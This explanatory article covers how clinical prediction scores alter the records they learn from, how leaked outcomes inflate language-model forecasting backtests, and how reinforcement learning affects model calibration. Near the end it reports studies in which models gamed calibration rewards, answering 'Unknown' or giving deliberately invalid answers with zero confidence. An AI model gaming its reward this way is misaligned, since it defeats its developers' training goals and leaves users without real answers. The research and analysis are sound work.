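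This works only if the record contains everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the patient's risk. If the doctors decided by how pale a patient looked, and nobody wrote it down, the evaluator would estimate a 50% chance of treatment for everyone, set every weight to 2, and get 28% again. She also needs some untreated patients of every kind. If the hospital always treats patients with low blood pressure, or those above a certain risk score, there are no untreated patients to represent that group.

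Large weights also make the estimate less precise. Here, the 100 untreated patients provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 2.5, the estimate is 50 out of 150, or 33%.

A patient who never receives antibiotics can't meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the recorded frequency of sepsis among such patients is zero, however ill they become. No weighting can change that. To check the risk without antibiotics, a hospital would have to use another outcome, such as organ failure or death.

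### Updating a score that doctors act on

Refitting is the usual remedy when a score's performance declines, but van Amsterdam and colleagues cite two warnings about it. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in 2019 that a model's performance may decline because doctors use it. In their 2021 paper, *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley and colleagues studied a series of updates, each made after doctors had acted on the previous version.

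In the radiotherapy example, refitting the model would make the harm permanent. The new model would predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which matches the records and is even further below the treatment threshold. It would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.71, and no later update would give anyone a reason to resume treatment.

Epic's second version is an update of this kind. All four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues had been using alerts from the first version, and each tuned the second on its own past records. Those records probably date from the years when the first version was issuing alerts, in which case they include patients treated because of an alert. The steady sepsis rates show no sign of the swings in the organ failure example, but this is limited reassurance because Wong and colleagues collected their data immediately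 after the change and did not set out to measure its effect on patients.

A silent test like the one Dutta and colleagues ran keeps the score from affecting the records, but it delays any benefit and can't show whether staff would use the score well. It is also hard to repeat once a hospital relies on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals needed one of them for patient care.

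Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that American and European regulators plan to monitor approved models mainly for predictive performance. They suggest also tracking treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. This takes little extra work where the records already exist, but it is hard to separate the model's effect from that of other changes happening at the same time. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the first version's alerts began. They warn that the study relied on billing codes, and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

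Another option is to predict two risks for each patient, one with treatment and one without. In the organ failure example, the score would show 20% and 40%, and a doctor could act on the difference. The developer would need either a trial of the treatment or the same assumptions as for weighting.

The strongest safeguard that van Amsterdam and colleagues propose is a trial that randomly gives the score to some staff and not others, then compares their patients' outcomes. This requires no assumptions about why doctors treat some patients and not others, but the trial has to be large. If 10% of patients with sepsis die, it needs about 6,400 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. That is nearly as many as the 7,401 in Wong and colleagues' four health systems. Detecting a fall to 9% takes about 27,000, and both numbers increase if the trial randomizes whole groups of staff.

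The staff without the score also produce records that it hasn't influenced, which the developer can use for the next update. But the patients of these staff go without the warnings. If patients in the organ failure example were treated only after a warning, there would be 20 cases per 100 of these patients that the score could have prevented.

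## Language models forecasting events they may already have read about

Developers often test language models' forecasting by backtesting. They choose a past date, ask the model to forecast as of that date events whose outcomes are now known, such as an election or a change in interest rates, and compare its probabilities with what happened. Backtesting gives scores at once, whereas forecasts of future events can take months to score. But the model may already have read about the outcomes, because people have since written about them and their accounts can reach it through its training text or a search engine.

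### How the outcomes reach the model

A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. Suppose a tester asks a model to forecast, as of January 2023, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of that year. If the model's cutoff is in 2025, its training text includes plenty of later economic news. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that the question itself need not appear in that text, because ordinary reporting on later events reveals the answer. They add that prompt instructions do not stop a model from recalling the answer.

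Many forecasting systems also search the web before answering. Testers usually set the search engine to return only pages dated before the chosen day. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, retrieving about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google's filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's.

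The answers got past the filter in several ways. One result was a missile database first published in 2017, but its editors had since added launches up to 2023. Another was a 2016 article with nothing new in its text, but its list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. A third page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 left almost no doubt about the answer to a question on whether there would be a war by 2024, because it included none.

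El Lahib and colleagues then gave 93 questions to an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Its Brier score was 0.244 without pages and 0.242 with only clean ones, close to the 0.25 from always answering 50%. With pages that contained strong clues or the answer, the score was 0.108. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average gain across a whole backtest would be smaller. The same model also judged which pages leaked, and it may have misread some of them in the same way when judging and when forecasting.

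### What a half-remembered answer does to calibration

Suppose that, without leakage, a model would forecast 0.6 for each of 100 events, and 60 of them happen. If leakage moves each forecast halfway to the outcome, the forecast becomes (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 for events that happened and (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 for events that didn't.

| | Forecast for events that happened | Forecast for events that did not | ECE | Brier score |
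| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Half memorised | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Fully memorised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A well-calibrated model might forecast 0.6 for each of a set of events, 60% of which happen. If partial memory of the outcomes moves each forecast halfway towards the truth, the model will give 0.8 to every event that happened and 0.3 to every event that didn't, which makes it look underconfident. Its Brier score will fall from 0.24 to 0.06, three quarters of the improvement that full memorisation would give.

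Suppose a language model has read about the outcomes of its test questions and puts every forecast on the correct side of 0.5. A developer who adjusts the model's temperature to fit those questions will make its forecasts of new events worse. Lowering the temperature moves a forecast of 0.8 closer to 1 and a forecast of 0.3 closer to 0, which reduces the log loss, so the best-fitting temperature is the lowest the software allows. At a temperature of 0.1, a calibrated forecast of 0.6 on a new question becomes 0.98. Such events still happen 60% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 38 percentage points, and its Brier score on these questions rises from 0.24 to 0.39.

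Leakage can also hide overconfidence, as it did for the forecaster in the first section who had already seen 20 of the outcomes. The ECE from a leaky backtest can therefore be too high or too low.

Zhang and Stadie turn the half-memorised case into a general rule. Let h be the honest forecast, Y the outcome, and w the fraction of the distance to the outcome that leakage moves the forecast. The new forecast is (1 − w)h + wY, and its error is (1 − w)(h − Y). Squaring this error and subtracting it from the honest squared error gives

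reduction in squared error = (h − Y)² × w(2 − w).

The second factor is 0.75 at w = 0.5 and still 0.51 at w = 0.3. gpt-oss-120b's drop from 0.242 to 0.108 is what we would expect if leaked pages had moved every forecast about a third of the way to the outcome.

Leakage lowers squared error most on surprising events. If a model would forecast 0.9 without leakage, and leakage moves that forecast halfway to the actual outcome, the squared error falls by 0.0075 when the event happens and by about 0.61 when it doesn't. Leakage on a few surprising events can therefore improve a backtest more than leakage on many expected ones.

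### Why comparing scores across the cutoff fails

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions resolved later. If the model scores much better on the earlier questions, the tester suspects that its training data included the answers.

Zhang and Stadie tried this check on five leading models, using questions whose answers the models could not have seen. The questions came from the archive of ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, and resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. Zhang and Stadie split each model's questions at the median resolution date. Relative to human crowds, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score, so a tester would have wrongly flagged all four for leakage.

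The gaps arose because a model has more relevant knowledge about the month after its cutoff than about a month a year later, and using that knowledge is legitimate. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, every gap shrank to 0.017 or less, and none was significant. This also makes it less likely that the developers had understated their cutoffs, since a model trained on data from after its stated cutoff should have kept its gap.

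The opposite mistake, missing real leakage, is also possible because a model with leaked answers can have similar scores before and after its cutoff. Suppose its Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before the cutoff. If no answers leaked, that is also the score it would get without leaked answers, but if some did, that score could be anything up to 1. Scores from after the cutoff don't narrow this range, because nobody knows how a model's score without leakage changes with time. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of additional questions would help.

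In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models, without search, about 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events. The four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 on questions labelled as later than the cutoff, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. Their scores on earlier questions differed by only about 0.03, and Li and colleagues took the absence of a sharp change as a sign that recall had little overall effect. By Zhang and Stadie's proof, leakage and other differences cancelling out could equally explain that absence.

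Li and colleagues label questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as later than the models' cutoffs, but they list cutoffs after that date for three of the four Claude models. The exception is Claude Opus 4.1, which has an estimated cutoff in March 2025. Its Brier score of 0.183 gives a skill score of about 15%, so a model can have some skill without either leaks or search.

### Two ways to measure a leak

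A tester needs information from outside the backtest to separate leakage from recency. One method is to look for a jump in the model's Brier score at its training cutoff. The effect of recency fades gradually, but leakage stops at the cutoff because the model can't have memorised later events. If the score is 0.15 on questions resolved just before the cutoff and 0.20 on those resolved just after, the jump of 0.05 measures leakage near that date, but not on much older questions.

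The other method uses a second model, the control, whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. Suppose the tested model's Brier score rises from 0.15 on questions that resolved before its cutoff to 0.21 on those that resolved after it, while the control's rises from 0.20 to 0.23 on the same questions. The control's increase of 0.03 can't come from leakage, so the tester attributes the remaining 0.03 of the tested model's increase to leakage and corrects its pre-cutoff score to 0.18. This works only if recency affects both models equally. If the control is weak and makes little use of recent knowledge, the tester will overestimate the leakage.

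To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included news-style articles about forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. When an article appeared 64 times, stating the outcome lowered the Brier score by 0.063 on average. The reduction was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The w(2 − w) rule fitted most groups but predicted too large an effect on the hardest questions, where the model learned less from the articles.

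The jump was 0.052 for the copy with the answers and 0.012 for the other, a change small enough to be due to chance. But the leak had improved the affected forecasts by only 0.024 on average, less than half the 0.052 jump. Part of the difference may come from damage to the later forecasts. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the copy with the answers had learned to favour "no" in general. On 543 later questions that the articles hadn't covered, it gave "yes" a probability 0.097 lower on average than the other copy did. A leak can therefore harm a model's calibration on new questions even if nobody recalibrates the model.

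Zhang and Stadie then applied the methods to current models. None of four models had a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with controls from other developers. In a simple comparison, five models looked better before a chosen date, but none showed significant leakage after correction with a well-matched control. When the control was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, the leakage estimate for one of the five rose to 0.055.

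Only GPT-5.5 showed a sign of leakage. Its advantage over related models, whose forecasts were made before the outcomes were known, dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions came before that date, and the comparison with other developers' models showed a smaller change of 0.034, which was not significant. The result is reasonable evidence of some leakage near the cutoff, but it can't be used to correct GPT-5.5's scores in general.

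The negative results are weaker evidence, because these tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 to 0.11. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were only 0.017 ahead of the best models. A leak too small for these tests to detect could reverse such a ranking.

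### Live questions, archives and screened search

The surest way to avoid leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when the models submit their forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, which also collects live questions and scores calibration directly.

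The main drawback of live tests is the delay. A forecast about an event three months away takes three months to score, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Models from different periods also answer different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust its scores for difficulty. The choice of questions depends on what is still undecided and easy to settle. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes live tests for including questions that matter little to most users, such as those about chess ratings and podcast rankings.

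A single live event can also provide too few cases to measure calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compares four models with a bookmaker over 104 matches. With 104 yes-or-no forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance.

A dated archive lets researchers test a model's forecasts without waiting for future events. It contains pages saved before the forecast date, and the model can search only those pages. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) built such an archive for FABench, a test described in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. It holds about 20.1 million English news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in the version current on the forecast date. Nothing in the archive can reveal a later outcome, but it lacks many pages from companies,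 regulators and government agencies.

To reach those pages, FABench can also search the live web and have a language model screen each result. The screening model receives the page and the forecast date but not the question, because a screener that has the answer can bias the evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a rival system whose screener had the answers. It blocked a legitimate prediction about award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction matched the result.

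In the web-only runs, the screener withheld 16% of about 302,600 results. When Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it found later information in only 14 (0.5%) that it had let through. All the screening cost about $1,200. The screener also removes some legitimate pages whose dates are unclear, and nobody can repeat the search exactly because the web keeps changing.

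Even if few search results contain information from after the forecast date, they can affect many questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, filtered results by date, screened them with a model and blocked websites that publish the outcomes. Another model still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining results. If a forecaster sees 20 results per question and the errors are independent, about 26% of questions will include at least one such result. Most of these results may be harmless, since the later information may be unrelated to the question.

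| Test | Waiting time | Evidence the model can use | Remaining leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live questions | Until each event is decided | Anything available today | None, if the outcome is truly unknown |
| Dated archive | None for past events | Only pages the builders saved | Training text |
| Screened web search | None for past events | Most of the web, except pages with unclear dates | Training text and pages the screener misses |

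Archives and screening cannot remove what a model learned in training. The forecast date therefore has to come after the model's training cutoff, and a set of questions becomes unusable for models trained on later text. Wang and colleagues address this by automatically generating new questions for any chosen date.

### FABench and the calibration of current models

FABench's first release has 287 yes-or-no questions, all posed as of 1 July 2026. They cover nine areas, from company earnings and interest rates to health and sport. Wang and colleagues tested eight recent models with and without search. They report accuracy as a rescaled Brier score, which the table converts back to the original scale. Always forecasting the base rate of 62% would give a Brier score of 0.236.

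| Model | Brier score without search | Brier score with search | ECE with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 0.058 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.139 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate with search, but Claude's ECE was nearly twice as high. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spread 287 forecasts evenly over the ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.06, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. Astra's result is consistent with perfect calibration. Claude's is probably too high to be chance, although many of the questions depend on the same economy and financial markets in the same few months, so one surprise could decide several of them. The ECE also doesn't show whether Claude's probabilities were too extreme or too cautious.

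Miscalibration may explain most of Claude's small deficit in accuracy. An ECE of 0.110 implies a reliability term of at least 0.110², or 0.012, in its Brier score. Chance would account for about 0.006 of that, so recalibration might recover at least 0.006 of the 0.008 difference between the two models' Brier scores.

Claude was the most accurate model without search, which may be partly because its training data is more recent. Its stated cutoff is June 2026, just before the forecast date, while Astra's is April. Most of the models were released after 1 July, and some developers don't publish cutoffs. Wang and colleagues argue that no model appears to have memorised the outcomes, because without search even the best did only modestly better than a constant forecast. This makes widespread memorisation unlikely, but a model could still have memorised a few outcomes.

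Search improved the Brier score of all eight models and lowered the ECE of all but Qwen3.6-35B, whose ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139. The archive alone provided about four fifths of the gain in accuracy, so most of the gain can't be due to leaked pages. Screened web search beat the archive by roughly 0.008 in Brier score on average. Any leakage through the screener probably had no larger an effect than that, and some of the difference must come from useful pages that only the web had.

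The models seem to differ more in how much they read than in their knowledge. Kimi K3, which was among the weaker models when tested without search, read about seven pages per question and gained the most from search. Claude read less than one page per question and gained much less.

More reading doesn't help when the published evidence is misleading. Before the release of Disney's live-action *Moana*, industry forecasters expected it to earn far more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. The models gave a 72% to 99% chance that it would exceed that figure, but it earned $43.1 million. Search did help with a forecast about the Bank of Korea. Without search, models gave a 60% to 83% chance that the bank would leave interest rates unchanged in July. After finding reports of a split vote and rising inflation, every model lowered its forecast to 30% or less, and the bank raised rates.

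Wang and colleagues also compared the models with Polymarket prices on 54 questions. Without search, every model did worse than the market. With search, six of the eight came close to it, and the best three scored slightly higher. Fifty-four questions are too few to show that any model beats the market. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, AIA Forecaster's developers said that even the 64 questions in their live test were too few to distinguish their system's performance from the market's.

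The market was also a weak benchmark on some questions. Of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket, half came from markets with less than about $10,400 in total trades. The other 21 were FABench's own questions, matched to similar contracts, all but two of which had slightly different rules.

Wang and colleagues caution that the first release supports broad comparisons better than detailed ones, because it has a single forecast date and each model answered each question only once per search setting. They also disclose that some questions were written when the outcomes were already visible. A question writer who knows what happened may choose events or thresholds that make the set easier or harder than questions about future events would be, even if no answer leaks to the forecaster.

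### Live results in 2026

In live tests, the best AI systems now perform close to the level of the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the gap had probably closed. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on its adjustment for question difficulty. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in early September.

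*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) allows a more direct comparison because people and bots answered questions in the same season. A team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked individually above every bot.

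These results concern overall accuracy, and the live evidence on calibration is older. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* scored models on more than 1,300 resolved events in 2025. It listed calibrated uncertainty among the models' emerging strengths but found that they had trouble combining information and forecasting shortly before an event was decided.

Even a leak-free test can credit a model with calibration that comes from someone else's forecasts. On ForecastBench's market questions, systems can see the current market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a similar pattern in the leaderboard. By 11 August, 442 forecasters had done worse on these questions than the prices they saw, and none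 had clearly done better after allowing for the number of comparisons.

A system that repeats a calibrated market price will also be calibrated, even if it has no other information about the event. Its forecasts are useful to someone who can't see the market, but they don't show how the system would do on a question that nobody trades. Access to market prices also affects tests of recalibration. In his backtest, Murphy found no clear overall gain from applying Platt scaling to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the market prices. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, the correction improved accuracy slightly, and the improvement was about twice as large when the model did not have the price.

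## Language models before and after reinforcement learning

A language model gives a probability when asked for a forecast, but it usually gives only an answer to a factual question, such as who discovered radium. To check calibration on factual questions, an evaluator must extract a confidence from the model. The result depends on the extraction method and on how developers trained the model. Reinforcement learning has improved models' answers, but afterward models often assign nearly full confidence to every answer.

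### Reading confidence from a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This penalises long answers, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of only 0.60. Evaluators therefore often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 here. Neither measure accounts for different wordings of the same answer. If a model writes "Marie Curie" 50% of the time and "Marie Skłodowska Curie" 30% of the time, it names her in 80% of its answers, but the more likely wording has a probability of only 0.5.

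An evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the question ten times and count how many answers agree. Answers that are worded differently can still be counted if she groups them by meaning, but asking ten times takes ten times as much computation as asking once. Counting also fails when the model has learned a popular misconception, because all ten answers will agree and be wrong.

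These methods can disagree because token probabilities and repeated answers reflect how likely the model is to give an answer, while a stated percentage is text the model generates. A model can write "95%" without giving the same answer 95% of the time. The methods can also disagree when a model reasons before answering, because it usually settles on an answer while reasoning and then copies it out with a token probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

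Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence on the same questions. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 (8B), the ECE was 0.23 when they asked the model whether an answer was right and used the probability it assigned to the word "true". The ECE was 0.51 when the model stated its confidence as a percentage and 0.44 when it used phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should always say which kind of confidence they tested. Stated confidence matters most to most users because they see only the text.

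### Before and after post-training

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, gave poorly calibrated probabilities on question answering. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. Lettered options help because they make the whole answer a single token. On open questions, the models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. Anthropic also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before giving one. This partly worked on new tasks, but the predictions were not well calibrated there.

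In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, using example conversations and reinforcement learning that rewards the answers people prefer. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report documented how post-training affected calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured this effect in six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probabilities of the answer letters as the measure of confidence.

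| Model | Accuracy before and after | ECE before post-training | ECE after, plain prompt | ECE after, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63%, 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74%, 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68%, 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81%, 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49%, 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
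| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73%, 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with the same plain prompt, and to 0.22 with the chat format, which marks who wrote each part of the conversation. Gemma 3 (4B) ended up with about the same ECE as a model that is almost certain of every answer and right 58% of the time.

Post-training combines several steps, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss in calibration came from reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting two possible causes. The models that developers use to score answers may give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right, and training on people's preferences may concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of others that could be correct.

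### What each kind of training rewards

Pretraining minimises log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time in the training text and with "Sydney" 30% of the time. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.61, while one that gives it a probability of 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.76. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, at least for text that the model hasn't memorised.

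A model calibrated in this way still makes false statements because it matches the frequencies of text, so the model in the example will write "Sydney" 30% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training would produce errors even if the text contained none. A model that has never read a person's birthday can do no better than give each date about the same probability. Those probabilities are calibrated, but any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that none of three popular chatbots gave the correct title or year when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation.

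Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training and evaluation reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so training does nothing to keep it accurate.

The same reward pushes token probabilities towards 1. Suppose a set of questions look alike to the model, and answer A is right for 60% of them and B for the other 40%. A pretrained model might choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Always choosing A would raise the average to 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore raises the probability of A towards 1, even though A is still right only 60% of the time. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, unless training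 also rewards variety, an optimal model can put all of its probability on a single response. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this kind of reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q after each answer and added a Brier penalty to the reward. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one,

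reward = c − (q − c)².

At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong answer scores −0.81. At a stated confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer loses only 0.01, which might seem to encourage a model to give wrong answers with low confidence.

It doesn't. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), by the calculation in the first section. The expected reward is therefore

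p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only if q = p, so the model does best to state its actual chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if the model states a confidence of 0.7, and 0.40 if it states a confidence of 1. An answer with a 40% chance has an expected reward of at most 0.16, and a deliberately wrong answer has at most 0.

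Damani and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both necessary paragraphs, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. It wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence. They tested it on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other question sets ranging from school mathematics to trivia.

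| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
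| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the ECE on HotpotQA but raised it on the other collections. Average confidence probably rose by the same amount on both, from about 93% to 100%. This estimate assumes that the model is overconfident at every confidence level, so that its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Accuracy rose by 23 percentage points on HotpotQA, more than confidence did, but by less than one point on the other collections.

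Other models fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B answered 61% of the HotpotQA questions correctly before training and gained less than two points, while its ECE rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 46% to 57% and the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372. But the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so it became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A lower ECE after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at judging its answers.

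The Brier penalty improved calibration. The model's ECE of 0.03 on 1,000 questions is about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance if its confidences were spread over ten bins. Its AUROC was 0.69, so it did not achieve this ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. The 0.9-point drop in accuracy could be due to chance, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

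On HotpotQA, the separate confidence model did nearly as well as the Brier penalty, but it required running two large models. The Brier penalty had a clearer advantage on the other datasets, where its Brier score was 0.21, against 0.27 for the separate model. Its ECE on those datasets was still large, at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also found that the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 1.

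The reward seems to matter more than the written analysis of doubts. Prompting the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.09 without writing the analysis and used fewer than half as many tokens.

A single answer with a confidence of 40% leaves out the other possible answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, a model gives a patient with fever and a bloody cough a 40% chance of tuberculosis, 30% of pneumonia and 30% of bronchitis. On a test with medical cases, a model trained this way gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses among three, compared with 0.65 among three answers drawn from the single-answer model. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, against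 55% for the single-answer model.

### Rewards that invite wrong answers

The Brier penalty works partly because it is bounded. With the log score, an honest model has an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model does better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, because its reward is then 0. This is true whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, or below about 2% if the reward for a right answer is 5 instead of 1. No finite reward for right answers removes the problem, because for a small enough p the expected log penalty exceeds the expected gain from being right.

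Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw at most five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, though it could also give an invalid answer. With the log score, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, for an accuracy of 0% and an ECE of 0. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the log-score version kept an accuracy of 59.5% and showed no sign of gaming the reward.

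Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find gaming on realistic questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on a similar version of HotpotQA, with two sources removed at random.

| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right answers, Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
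| Right answers, double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Right answers, log penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward for honestly reported confidence from p² to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. As expected from this, accuracy fell by a larger proportion on harder questions. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. When it had all the sources, the log penalty lowered its accuracy by only about one point, probably because it was more likely to answer correctly. It is unclear why Damani and colleagues' larger model did not game the reward, even though they had removed paragraphs from its training questions.

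Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards resist gaming in general, starting from a proposal by Kalai and colleagues. In a quiz where a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a player needs to be more than 75% sure to benefit from answering.

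Suppose a model enters every quiz whose threshold t is below its stated confidence q. If the quizzes have weights of 2(1 − t), the average reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is Damani and colleagues' reward. Other positive weights give other rewards that favour both honesty and effort, provided the total reward stays finite for every confidence below 1.

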